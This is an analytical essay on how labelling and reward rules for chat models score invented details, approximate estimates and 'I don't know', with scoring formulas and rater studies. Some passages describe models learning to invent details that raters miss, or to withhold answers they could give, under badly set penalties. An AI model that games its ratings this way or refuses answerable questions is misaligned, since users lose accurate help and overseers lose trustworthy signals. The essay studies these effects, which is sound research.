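The honesty scale measures whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness:

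- 1: confident and entirely wrong;
- 2: confident with major errors, or unconfident and entirely wrong;
- 3: "I don't know", or confident with minor errors, or unconfident with significant mistakes;
- 4: correct but unconfident, or slightly mistaken with a general expression of doubt;
- 5: correct and confident, or slightly mistaken but precise about where the mistake may lie.

A non-answer therefore scores the same as a confident answer with a small error. It scores higher than a confident answer that is badly wrong, but lower than an attempt that is roughly right and expresses doubt. "Roughly two hours" should score at least 4. A judge who thinks it correct can fault it only for being unconfident, and a judge who counts the ten minutes as a small mistake should still recognize that "roughly" expresses doubt. An answer that specifies exactly which part is an estimate can reach 5, the same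 score as a confident correct answer.

The scale is lenient about one invented detail if the rest of the answer is sound. Suppose a model writes a page about the islands and makes up the year the ferry service began. If the year is wrong and the judge considers it a minor error, the page scores 3, the same as "I don't know". A reply giving only the made-up year would score 1 because it would be entirely wrong.

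For truthfulness, the judge instead looks for hallucinations, meaning statements that conflict with facts about the world, the user's input or other parts of the answer, and scores the answer by their extent. An answer scores 1 if it is completely hallucinated, 4 if it has a slight hallucination that doesn't affect its main points, and 5 if it has none. The scale has no separate entry for a non-answer, so on a literal reading "I don't know" scores 5 because it contains no hallucination, the same score as a long and accurate answer.

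Any penalty for a non-answer then has to come from the honesty, instruction-following and helpfulness scores. Even on the helpfulness scale, the lowest grades describe answers with inaccurate or fabricated content, and the middle grade describes an accurate and useful answer. "I don't know" is neither inaccurate nor useful, so the AI judge has to choose a grade without clear guidance. The overall score will depend on that choice and on how a developer combines the four scores.

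HelpSteer2 has a scale with nearly the opposite treatment of non-answers. Wang, Dong, Delalleau and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia described this dataset in *HelpSteer2* (2024), and the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons later extended it. Human annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, one of which was correctness. That scale covers completeness as well as accuracy:

- 4: fully correct, with nothing necessary missing and nothing invented;
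- 3: mostly correct, with a little missing but no hallucinations;
- 2: a mix of correct and incorrect information, possibly with minor hallucinations;
- 1: mostly wrong or incomplete, possibly with several hallucinations;
- 0: completely wrong, or no attempt at the task.

An answer loses one point for leaving out a small detail and can lose two for making one up. The page about the islands would score 3 without the founding year and probably 2 with a false one. In such cases the scale ranks invention below omission. But "I don't know" scores 0 because it makes no attempt at the task, and an entirely invented answer also scores 0. An annotator who follows the scale should never prefer a bare non-answer to a rough but mostly accurate reply.

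Annotators may not always read it this way. Someone might regard "I don't know" as a correct statement about the model, or as the right response to an unanswerable question, and give it a higher score. The wording also doesn't cover approximate answers. "Roughly two hours" could be completely correct or slightly incomplete, depending on how exact the annotator thinks the answer should be.

An answer that makes no claims can get the top score on UltraFeedback's truthfulness scale, but not on HelpSteer2's correctness scale, which combines accuracy with completeness, so missing content lowers the score. Someone who reads only the names of the criteria could miss this difference.

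### An invention-first rule for pictures

The clearest example of a rule that treats invented details as worse than other errors comes from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes the training of LLaVA-RLHF, a model that answers questions about pictures. Such models often describe objects that aren't in the picture, and the researchers wanted comparisons that would discourage this.

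Raters had to look for hallucinations first, defined as inaccuracies unsupported by the image or by knowledge of the world. If one answer contained more hallucinations than the other, they had to choose the more honest answer. They chose by helpfulness only when both answers were free of hallucinations.

Under this rule, no amount of helpfulness makes up for a hallucination. Suppose one answer describes a harbour in useful detail but mentions a lighthouse that isn't there, and the other is just "There is a boat." The rater must prefer the short answer, however much the user wanted the detail. "I can't tell what this shows" would also beat the detailed answer, provided the rater counts it as free of hallucinations. The instruction that the assistant should attempt the task appears under helpfulness, so it applies only when both answers are free of hallucinations.

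The definition doesn't mention rounding, so raters have to decide whether an approximation is an inaccuracy. If there are eleven people on the quay and a model writes "about ten", a sensible rater would see nothing false in that. A strict rater could call it inaccurate and prefer an answer that says "some people". The strict rater's judgement about the count would be doubtful, but given that judgement, the choice would follow the order of priorities correctly.

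The rule is easier to defend here than it would be for general chat. Raters have the picture in front of them, so they can usually see whether an object is there. The two answers also came from the same model, which had already learned to respond to questions about pictures, so raters probably saw few outright refusals. A company that copied the rule into instructions for open questions about history or medicine would lose the first advantage, and perhaps both.

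### Severity weights from translation

Some instructions give each error a number, so that a serious error can outweigh several small ones. Translators used such systems before chat models existed. One of the most influential is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for recording errors in a translation. An annotator marks the faulty words and assigns each error a category and a severity.

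Freitag, Foster, Grangier and colleagues (2021) applied MQM to machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They asked professional translators to mark the errors and used the following weights:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Non-translation | 25 |

A major error is one that may mislead or confuse the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in an important part of the text. Minor errors are noticeable but don't have this effect. "Non-translation" covers output so bad that the annotator can't sensibly mark individual errors in it.

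In MQM, the severity of an error depends on its consequences for the reader, not on its category. Both addition (content that the source text doesn't contain) and omission (content that the translator left out) can be minor or major. Adding a harmless adjective to a ferry timetable notice might be minor, while leaving out "except Sundays" would be major because passengers would turn up for a ferry that doesn't run.

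Freitag and colleagues tried several weights for a major error and settled on 5 largely because it gave a stable ranking of translation systems. The weights don't measure harm, so the 5 doesn't mean a misleading error does five times as much damage as a clumsy phrase. A company that used these weights for chat answers would need its own reasons for the ratio.

It would also have to decide how to treat omissions. In translation, the source text shows what the output should contain, so an empty page is an obvious failure, but a chat question comes with no such text. If a company keeps the heavy weight for additions and drops the one for omissions, an empty answer would receive no penalty. None of the chat documents discussed above uses MQM's weights, so the two fields share a method, but there's no evidence of direct borrowing.

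Developers can also add weights after the annotators have finished. In the reward models that Nvidia built on HelpSteer2, a formula combined the scores for the five qualities into one reward and gave correctness the largest weight. The annotators' instructions didn't contain that ranking. A company could tell its raters to treat all faults evenly and still penalize invented details more heavily later.

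Sorted by form, the published rules look like this:

| Rule | Form | Invented detail | Non-answer | Approximate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, training | Order, helpfulness first | Secondary to usefulness | Usually loses | Wins if more useful |
| Ouyang and colleagues, evaluation | Order with an exception | Usually loses | Beats a clearly less truthful answer | Can win through the exception |
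| Lambert | One question about helpfulness | Not mentioned | One kind is a listed fault | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Order with worked examples | Bottom two places if wrong | Middle place | No place of its own |
| Cui and colleagues, honesty | Ordinal scale, 1–5 | 1 to 3 if confident and wrong | 3 | 4 or 5 if doubts are stated |
| Cui and colleagues, truthfulness | Ordinal scale, 1–5 | 1 to 4 | 5, read literally | 5 if accepted as true |
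| Wang and colleagues, correctness | Ordinal scale, 0–4 | 0 to 2 | 0 | Probably 3 or 4 |
| Sun and colleagues | Invention-first | Loses to an answer without one | Can't lose on the first test | Depends on the rater's tolerance |
| Freitag and colleagues, translation | Weights | 1 or 5 as an addition | Probably 25 if nothing is translated | Minor or major, by effect |

Only the LLaVA-RLHF rule strictly ranks avoiding invented details above usefulness. The InstructGPT evaluation rule comes close but makes an exception for useful answers with small errors, and the honesty scale explicitly rewards people or models for stating their doubts. The belief that labelling instructions generally rank made-up facts last, below saying nothing, fits some of these documents much better than others.

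### The case for ranking invention as the worst fault

The documents give few reasons for their rankings. Someone who wanted to defend a strict rule could build the case from four claims:

1. Readers can't tell an invented detail from a real one.
2. They act on what they read.
3. Discovering one invention gives them reason to distrust everything else.
4. Raters miss many inventions, so a rule has to be severe to have any effect.

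The claim about readers is strongest for exact details. People tend to take precision as a sign of knowledge, so "1 hour 52 minutes" suggests that the model has seen a timetable. An invented detail therefore suggests that the answer doesn't need checking, while a vague or clumsy answer hints that it does. This is a reason to judge an invented detail more harshly than an honest estimate that is wrong by the same amount.

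But exact details are also the easiest to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Because the citations named particular decisions, the airline's lawyers could look for them, and they couldn't find the cases. A vague claim that "courts have often held" the same thing might have gone unnoticed much longer. Readers can't see that a detail is invented, but they can't see that it comes from an outdated timetable either. That is a reason to discourage all confident mistakes, and it justifies treating invention as worse only if false precision makes readers less likely to check.

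The same case is evidence that people act on invented details. The lawyers relied on the invented decisions in court, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. But most details in most answers matter much less. A wrong founding year in a page about a ferry company will rarely matter to a tourist, and the harm from a wrong crossing time depends on how wrong it is. This is why InstructGPT's evaluation rule makes an exception outside high-stakes domains, and why OpenAI ties its advice on uncertainty to how serious an error would be.

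A defender of the flat rule can reply that treating every invented detail as serious seems prudent when raters can't tell which ones will do damage. The InstructGPT raters couldn't see how a customer would use an output. For a time Ouyang and colleagues asked them to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation.

Raters can't see the harm done by a non-answer either. A passenger who is told "I don't know" may miss a connection that a rough estimate would have helped them catch, or may ask a less careful source. Raters' ignorance of the stakes would therefore justify a strict rule only if invented details usually did more harm than missing information, and that will differ between legal research and holiday planning.

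A simple calculation supports the argument from trust. Suppose a reader thinks a chat model is equally likely to invent 1% or 20% of its details. The reader checks one detail at random and finds that it is invented. This result is twenty times as likely if the rate is 20%, so the reader should now be about 95% confident in the higher rate. The reader's estimate of the chance that any other detail is invented should rise from 10.5% to about 19%, even if that detail is true.

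An honest mistake usually casts doubt on less of the answer than an invented detail does. If the model copied a crossing time from an old timetable, the reader has reason to doubt its other timetable figures but not the name of the harbour. If it invented the time, the reader has reason to doubt the name too. This argument for treating invention as worse assumes that the reader can find out which of the two happened, which is often impossible.

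The trust argument is weakest as a reason to prefer non-answers. People stop relying on an assistant that keeps telling them it doesn't know, even if each reply is honest. A labelled approximation doesn't carry the same risk to trust as an unlabelled invention. A reader who was told "roughly two hours, judging by the distance" and finds that the crossing takes two hours and ten minutes learns that the estimate was reasonable. If the estimate had been badly wrong, the reader would still have known from the label which part of the answer to doubt. The argument therefore supports a heavy penalty for unlabelled invention and a much lighter one, or none, for an approximation whose wording matches the evidence for it.

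The last claim, that severity makes up for what raters miss, treats the rule as a kind of deterrent. A city that catches few fare-dodgers may set a high fine for those it does catch. If raters overlook many invented details, and there is some evidence that they do, a model might learn that inventing details usually improves its ratings, unless raters heavily penalize the few they notice.

However, a severe penalty only deters invented details if raters can recognise them. Raters who suspect any exact figure they can't confirm will also penalise memorised facts and honest estimates. A heavier penalty makes these false alarms more damaging and doesn't help raters notice inventions they would otherwise miss. For that, they need the source text, time to look things up, or permission to skip questions they can't judge, which both the InstructGPT and the Hugging Face raters had.

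## When the ranking makes a non-answer beat an approximate answer

Even a fairly small penalty for invented details can make "I don't know" score higher than an approximate answer. How large the penalty must be depends on how often the model is right and on what the rater counts as wrong.

### The break-even point

Suppose a developer awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a non-answer and $-c$ for an invented one. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns it on average

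$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is above zero, and answering therefore beats "I don't know", when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If an invented answer loses as many points as a right one gains ($c = 1$), the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With $c = 3$ the threshold is 75%, and with $c = 9$ it is 90%. Exams with five options per question sometimes deduct a quarter of a mark for a wrong choice, which gives a threshold of 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state a confidence threshold in test questions uses the same formula.

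A model that is 80% sure of a ferry time should therefore give it if $c$ is 3 and withhold it if $c$ is 9. Either policy could be right, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with how much good a right one does.

A scoring scale implies a minimum chance of being right at which a guess is worth making, even if nobody chose that threshold. It equals the gap between the scores for a wrong answer and a non-answer, divided by the gap between the scores for a wrong answer and a right one. On HelpSteer2's correctness scale, a non-answer and an entirely wrong answer both score 0, so the threshold is 0% and the model should always guess. The honesty scale of *UltraFeedback* gives a threshold of 50% for a confident one-line answer. Its truthfulness scale, read literally, gives 100%, because "I don't know" earns full marks.

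The formula assumes that raters always recognise an invention. If $c$ is 3 but raters accept half of the invented answers as right, the threshold drops from 75% to 50%. If they instead catch every invention but wrongly mark one in ten right answers as invented, the threshold rises to 83%. If they wrongly mark one in four, a right answer scores zero on average, because it gains 1 point three times out of four and loses 3 points the fourth time. The model then can't do better than "I don't know", even when it is certain of the answer. With $c = 9$, this happens when raters wrongly mark only one in ten right answers.

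### Why long answers suffer more

Most chat answers contain several details, and under some guidelines, including those for HalluTruthQA, one bad detail fails the whole answer. If an answer has ten details and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The answer fails about 40% of the time, although 95% of its details are right on average.

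With $c = 1$ the ten-detail answer is still worth giving, but with $c = 3$ it isn't. The table shows how many details an answer can contain before a non-answer scores better.

| Penalty $c$ | Chance of being right needed | Most details at 5% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13 |
| 3 | 75% | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 |

These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a model that confuses two islands will get the harbour, the operator and the crossing time all wrong. The same number of errors then affects fewer answers, so 40% is probably an overestimate.

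The result is very different if raters score each detail separately. Ten details then earn 9.5 points on average and lose $0.5c$, so the answer is worth giving until $c$ reaches 19. The details are equally reliable in both cases, but under the stricter rule one wrong detail also cancels the credit for the other nine.

According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said in a 2023 talk on truthfulness that completely wrong long answers are extremely rare. Long answers usually mix right and wrong information, and in an extreme case a hundred lines of code may contain a single error.

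Under an all-or-nothing rule, a model can also do better than not answering by leaving out the details it is least sure of. Cutting the answer from ten details to five raises the chance of passing from 60% to 77%, which is enough for $c = 3$. The first sign of an overly strict rule may therefore be short, vague answers, and the model may refuse outright only when it has nothing safe to say.

### No credit for being close

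If a rater can only mark answers right or wrong, an answer that is off by ten minutes either falls within the tolerance and gets no penalty, or gets the same penalty as an answer that is off by ten hours.

Suppose again that the model can tell from the distance only that the crossing takes between 90 and 150 minutes, with every length equally likely. Its best estimate is 120 minutes. That estimate is right one time in six if the rater accepts anything within 5 minutes of the true time, half the time if the rater accepts anything within 15 minutes, and always if the rater accepts anything within 30. With $c = 1$, the model should give the estimate only if the rater allows more than 15 minutes either way. The threshold rises to 22.5 minutes with $c = 3$ and 27 with $c = 9$. If the instructions set no tolerance, whether the model should give the estimate depends on the rater's own tolerance.

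A graded score would avoid this. If an exact answer earned 1 point and credit fell steadily to 0 at an error of one hour, the estimate of two hours would average 0.75 points, because its average error is 15 minutes. The estimate would always beat a non-answer that earned 0.

Right-or-wrong marking also gives no credit for being informative. "Somewhere between one and four hours" is certain to be right, so it scores at least as well as "roughly two hours", even though it is much less useful to someone planning a connection.

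### One estimate under three rules

Suppose the crossing takes two hours and ten minutes, and a rater compares "Roughly two hours, judging by the distance" with "I don't know". Which answer the rater prefers depends on the rule and on how they judge the ten-minute difference. One rater accepts the estimate as true, another sees a small inaccuracy, and the strictest treats the figure as made up and wrong.

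Under the invention-first rule from LLaVA-RLHF, the first rater finds no hallucination in either answer and chooses the estimate because it is more helpful. The other two count the estimate as a hallucination, however small its error, so they have to choose "I don't know".

Suppose the weighted sum gives the estimate 3 points for usefulness and the non-answer 0, then deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, as in the translation scheme. The estimate scores 3 if the rater finds no error, 2 if the rater finds a minor one and −2 if the rater finds a major one, so it loses to the non-answer only in the last case.

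The last rule averages four scales of the kind used in UltraFeedback: instruction-following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. In that order, "I don't know" might plausibly score 1, 1, 3 and 5, an average of 2.5. The estimate might get 5, 4, 4 and 5 from the first rater (average 4.5), 5, 3, 4 and 4 from the second (average 4), and 5, 1, 2 and 1 from the third (average 2.25).

| Rule | Accepts the estimate | Sees a small inaccuracy | Sees an invented detail |
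|---|---|---|---|
| Invention-first | Estimate wins | Non-answer wins | Non-answer wins |
| Weighted sum | Estimate wins, 3 to 0 | Estimate wins, 2 to 0 | Non-answer wins, 0 to −2 |
| Average of four scales | Estimate wins, 4.5 to 2.5 | Estimate wins, 4 to 2.5 | Non-answer wins, 2.5 to 2.25 |

If the rater accepts the estimate, the non-answer does not win under any of the rules. The rules differ in the middle column, where a small inaccuracy makes the estimate lose only under the invention-first rule. Under the other two, the non-answer wins only if the rater judges the estimate much more harshly.

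A judge who decides that the estimate is wrong marks it down for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, so the average counts one judgement three times. The result also depends on which scales are included. If a developer kept only honesty and truthfulness, the two answers would tie at 4 on the second rater's scores. The helpfulness score for "I don't know" is uncertain, but raising it from 1 to 3 lifts the non-answer's average to 3 and doesn't change any of the winners.

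A non-answer may also outscore an approximate answer without that comparison reaching the training data. In the original UltraFeedback pipeline, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* describes it, a judge scored four answers to a prompt, and the developers paired the highest-scoring one with a random choice from the other three. "I don't know" could therefore be the preferred answer only if it scored highest of all four. If one of the others was a good full answer, the approximate answer and the non-answer could appear only as rejected answers, and the data would not show which of them was better. The newer methods in the same paper choose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, so they would tend to skip pairs with close scores, such as 2.5 and 2.25.

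### What a comparison leaves out

Once a developer reduces the scores to a winner and a loser, an estimate that lost narrowly looks the same as a made-up court case that lost by a wide margin.

The reward model still learns gaps of different sizes, but it gets them from how consistently raters choose one answer over the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if a fraction $q$ of raters prefer $A$ to $B$, the gap in reward that fits their choices best is

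$$r(A) - r(B) = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A 60% win rate gives a gap of about 0.4, and a 95% win rate gives about 2.9. As agreement approaches 100%, the best-fitting gap grows without bound, and in practice only the model's limits and the length of training stop it.

Raters can easily come to agree more about which answer is worse without the error in it being more serious. Suppose that under instructions to pick the more helpful answer, 60% of raters prefer "roughly two hours" to "I don't know". The estimate leads by 0.4 in log-odds. The company then adopts an invention-first rule and tells raters that any figure without a source is an invention. Now 95% choose "I don't know", and the estimate trails by 2.9. The ten-minute error is no more serious than before, but the new rule is easy to apply, so nearly all raters apply it the same way.

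A fabricated legal precedent does far more harm than a trivial, visible fault, but a rater needs time and a legal database to find it. If 40% of raters miss the fabrication and prefer the answer that contains it, the honest answer's reward is only 0.4 higher. The reward model would then penalize the trivial fault about seven times as heavily as the fabrication.

The last step of training passes this difference on to the chat model. At the theoretical optimum with $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 19 if its win rate is 95%, but by only 1.5 if its win rate is 60%.

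Developers who collect several judgements per pair often keep only the majority's choice, which widens the gaps further. If five independent raters each have a 60% chance of preferring $A$, the majority prefers it about 68% of the time, and the gap grows from 0.4 to about 0.8. If each has a 95% chance, the gap grows from 2.9 to about 6.8.

Real reward models follow agreement less closely than the formula suggests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on two datasets with several annotators per pair and tested each on 500 new pairs. In one dataset, MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair and may call it a tie. After training on the majority's choices, the model predicted an average win probability for the response it scored higher of 0.79 on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, and still 0.66 on pairs that most annotators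 had called a tie. Training on every individual judgement lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58, which fits the expected effect of majority voting.

The figure for ties overstates the problem somewhat. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability for whichever answer the reward model favoured, so it can't be lower than 0.5, and any random difference between the two scores pushes it up. But they also found that the models preferred one answer about as strongly in disputed pairs as in agreed ones. If raters are split between an estimate and a non-answer, the reward model may therefore favour one much more strongly than the split justifies.

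### Ties and strengths of preference

Developers often discard ties, although ties are evidence that two answers are about equally good. Suppose 80% of raters call the estimate and the non-answer a tie, 15% prefer the non-answer and 5% prefer the estimate. If the developer drops the ties, the non-answer wins three-quarters of the remaining comparisons and gets a lead of 1.1. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides would give it a lead of 0.2. A strict rule that persuades only a small minority of raters can therefore have a large effect if the other raters are indifferent and their ties are dropped.

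Meta didn't offer its raters a tie when it collected preferences for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a forced choice, after which raters marked their preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta used these ratings to put some of the missing information about strength back into training, by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

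$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big)$$

The margin is subtracted from the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers before the loss is calculated. Without a margin, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31. With a margin of 3, the gap has to be 4 to give the same loss. Strong preferences get larger margins, so they push the scores further apart than weak ones do, even if each pair has only one rater.

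Meta tried a small and a large set of margins for its helpfulness reward model and measured how often each version picked the answer that raters had preferred:

| Rating of the chosen answer | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
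| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

The margins helped a little, mostly on pairs with a clear winner. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. But accuracy only measures whether the reward model gets the order right, so it doesn't show whether the gaps between scores became more sensible. Meta also found that the margins, especially the large ones, pushed scores towards two extremes. It warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes and suggested more work on calibrating rewards.

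When a reward model is trained with a margin that grows with the strength of raters' preferences, a severity ranking can affect it directly. If the instructions describe invented details as one of the worst faults, raters have a reason to mark the answer without one as "significantly better", which increases the margin. The larger margin is useful when the other answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, but it makes the error worse when the other answer is "roughly two hours" and the rater has mistaken it for an invention.

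UltraFeedback's developers also trained a reward model with margins, but based them on the difference between the two answers' scores, rescaled to at most 1. In the ferry example, dividing by the largest possible difference, 4, would give the non-answer's narrow win a margin of 0.06 and the estimate's clear win with the most lenient judge a margin of 0.5. The narrow win therefore gets a much smaller margin, although the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens past it. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) recommends a margin that separates good answers from bad ones without overly penalising subtle differences, and explores setting it automatically from the reward model's confidence.

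Meta later dropped the margin for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also filtered out pairs with similar responses, but for some prompts it had annotators edit the chosen answer to improve it. The reward model then learned to rank the edited version above the original. An annotator could change "1 hour 52 minutes" to "roughly two hours", and the resulting pair would show that the approximation is better than the invented figure. Comparing either answer with "I don't know" can't show that.

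Developers can also train a reward model to predict each answer's score directly. Zhang and colleagues tried this on HelpSteer2, whose annotators score answers separately. The model trained on combined scores put two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on which was better, and 0.86 points apart when they agreed on a tie. The gap for ties is again too large, but the scores have a fixed scale, so a developer can see how many points an answer loses for an invented detail.

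### Schulman's argument about guessing

In his 2023 talk, Schulman argued that reinforcement learning could teach a model when to answer and when to admit uncertainty. According to The Decoder, he thought language models can tell whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. Example answers can teach a model how to express doubt, but not when to express it. Learning when requires a reward that makes the model answer above some level of confidence and withhold an answer below it.

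Schulman saw a difficulty in that OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings. It predicted which of two answers was better, but had no effective signal of how much better, more informative or more correct that answer was. Raters also made mistakes, partly because they lacked the information to check a claim. The abstract of another talk he gave that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023), describes the whole method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the desired result and the actual one.

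A ranking alone can't settle when a model should answer, because the break-even formula also depends on $c$. Everyone may agree that a right answer is better than "I don't know", which is better than an invented answer. That order is the same whether $c$ is 1 or 9, but a model that is 60% sure should answer if $c$ is 1 and shouldn't if $c$ is 9.

Rankings from many raters do contain an implied penalty, though. Bradley–Terry turns agreement into reward gaps, and $c$ is the gap between a non-answer and an invented answer, divided by the gap between a right answer and a non-answer. Suppose the reward model can tell the three kinds of answer apart and reproduces the raters' choices exactly:

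| Right answer beats non-answer | Non-answer beats invention | Implied $c$ | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.14 | 12% |
| 60% | 95% | 7.3 | 88% |

In the second row, raters miss many inventions, and the model learns to guess when it is only 12% sure. In the third, they catch the inventions but also distrust right answers they can't confirm, and the model learns to stay silent unless it is 88% sure. Ranking data therefore encodes a penalty for guessing, but its size depends on what raters notice and agree on, and nobody has chosen it to match the harm a wrong answer does. This supports Schulman's conclusion and adds that the penalty can be either too small or too large.

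Goldberg (2023), in an essay restating and extending Schulman's case, suggested rewards that are very high for correct answers, medium-low for abstaining and strongly negative for incorrect answers. He added that this is "not easy to get right", and that a model may learn to say "I don't know" too often. It may instead never learn to say it, because reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model already produces. He therefore suggested starting with example answers that include some non-answers.

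Some later work sets the penalty directly. *TruthRL*, a method for training models on factual questions, gives a positive reward for a correct answer, a negative reward for a false one and a neutral reward for "I don't know". The developer then knows the value of $c$, but someone still has to decide which answers count as correct, and whether an approximate answer like "roughly two hours" does.

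## What raters choose in practice

Raters tend to dislike non-answers when left to their own judgement. Labelling instructions can make them prefer "I don't know" to a useful estimate only if the instructions include a rule strict enough to overcome that dislike. Most of the relevant experiments had no such rule, so they show how raters choose without one.

### Refusals and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much different faults lower a rater's opinion of an answer. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most from four language models and the rest from human writers. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten faults it contained, including factual errors, repetition and refusing a reasonable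 request. The researchers used regression to estimate how many points each fault takes off the overall score.

Refusals lowered the score the most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the user's text also lowered it, but by much less. The estimate for refusals rests on few cases, because only about 2% of the texts, probably fewer than 20, were refusals. But the crowdworkers agreed closely on which texts were refusals, which are easier to spot than factual errors. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

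Factual errors had little weight in the overall scores, perhaps because the people giving those scores noticed the errors and didn't mind much, or perhaps because they didn't notice them. Nobody had asked them to check anything, while the other group had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google.

The result is also weaker evidence about "I don't know" answers than it seems. Refusals counted as a fault only if the request was reasonable, and nearly any model can summarise an article or describe a product. Someone annoyed by a model that won't write a summary may still accept one that admits it doesn't know a ferry's crossing time.

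Zhang and colleagues classified the causes of annotator disagreements sampled from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and a disagreement could have several causes. In both datasets, 4% of the sampled disagreements were over answers in which a model declined because of its limited abilities. In one example, a user typed a garbled sum ("Three x 9 minus s3v3n"), and one answer called it impossible to evaluate while the other offered an interpretation. Another 4 to 5% were over whether to comply or refuse. Errors, including hallucinations, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and length played a part in 38% and 44%, respectively.

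Raters seldom disagreed over whether an attempt is better than a non-answer. They may have seen few such pairs, or seen many and agreed about them, and a sample of disagreements can't show which. In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements were over pairs of refusals, so how a model declines also matters to raters. For example, they might much prefer "I don't know, but the ferry company's website will have it" to "I don't know".

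### False details in longer answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested directly whether raters prefer a wrong answer to a brief one. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. Some versions were correct, and others contained factual or language errors. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50.

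The "minor" factual errors were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers, so they were close to invented details. In an answer about coping with stress, the minor errors included meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen". The version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing.

The researchers recruited 377 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 20 "expert" annotators, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the topics. They also used GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early version of Anthropic's model, as judges. Everyone compared answers in pairs. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of $d$ points implies an expected score of

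$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

with a tie counting as half a win. Applying this formula to the published ratings gives the following expected scores for the correct answer:

| Correct answer compared with | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error, same length | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Several major errors, same length | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Several minor errors, twice as long | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |
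| Several major errors, twice as long | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |

A single made-up name or number barely affected anyone's choice. The crowd preferred the longer answer even when it contained several major errors. The experts were better at rejecting major errors, but split evenly between a short correct answer and a longer one with several minor errors. Both AI judges preferred the longer one.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Each expert judged only ten pairs, and the crowd and the experts hardly agreed beyond chance on the pairs both had judged (Cohen's kappa 0.08). Wu and Aji also didn't include non-answers such as "I don't know", which raters who prefer 100 words to 50 will presumably like even less than a short answer.

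Both experiments are from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete. Current models are less likely to make obvious errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee, and the errors that remain are probably harder to spot. If so, raters who don't check facts will miss a larger share of them.

### Cautious wording attracts suspicion

How confident an answer sounds affects whether raters notice its errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the language models hidden instructions about tone, including one to be cautious, defensive and uncertain and another to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of texts, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

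| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in the cautious texts about half as often as in the assertive ones. The crowdworkers marked errors in the cautious texts three times as often. The researchers' percentages are uncertain because they checked 300 texts spread over five kinds of instruction, but the two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders.

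When tone misleads raters, a strict rule against invented details could favour the text that is more likely to be wrong. Suppose raters compare a cautious text with an assertive one under the invention-first rule from LLaVA-RLHF, they spot errors at the crowdworkers' rates, and errors in the two texts are independent. Only one text would have a marked error in about 9% of pairs, and the assertive text would win about three-quarters of those. With the researchers' marks, only one text would have a marked error in 31% of pairs, and the cautious text would win about 70% of those.

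In nearly all the other pairs, the raters would find no error in either text and choose by helpfulness. They would probably choose the assertive text in those pairs too. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and its overall quality score, and the cautious texts got the lowest scores.

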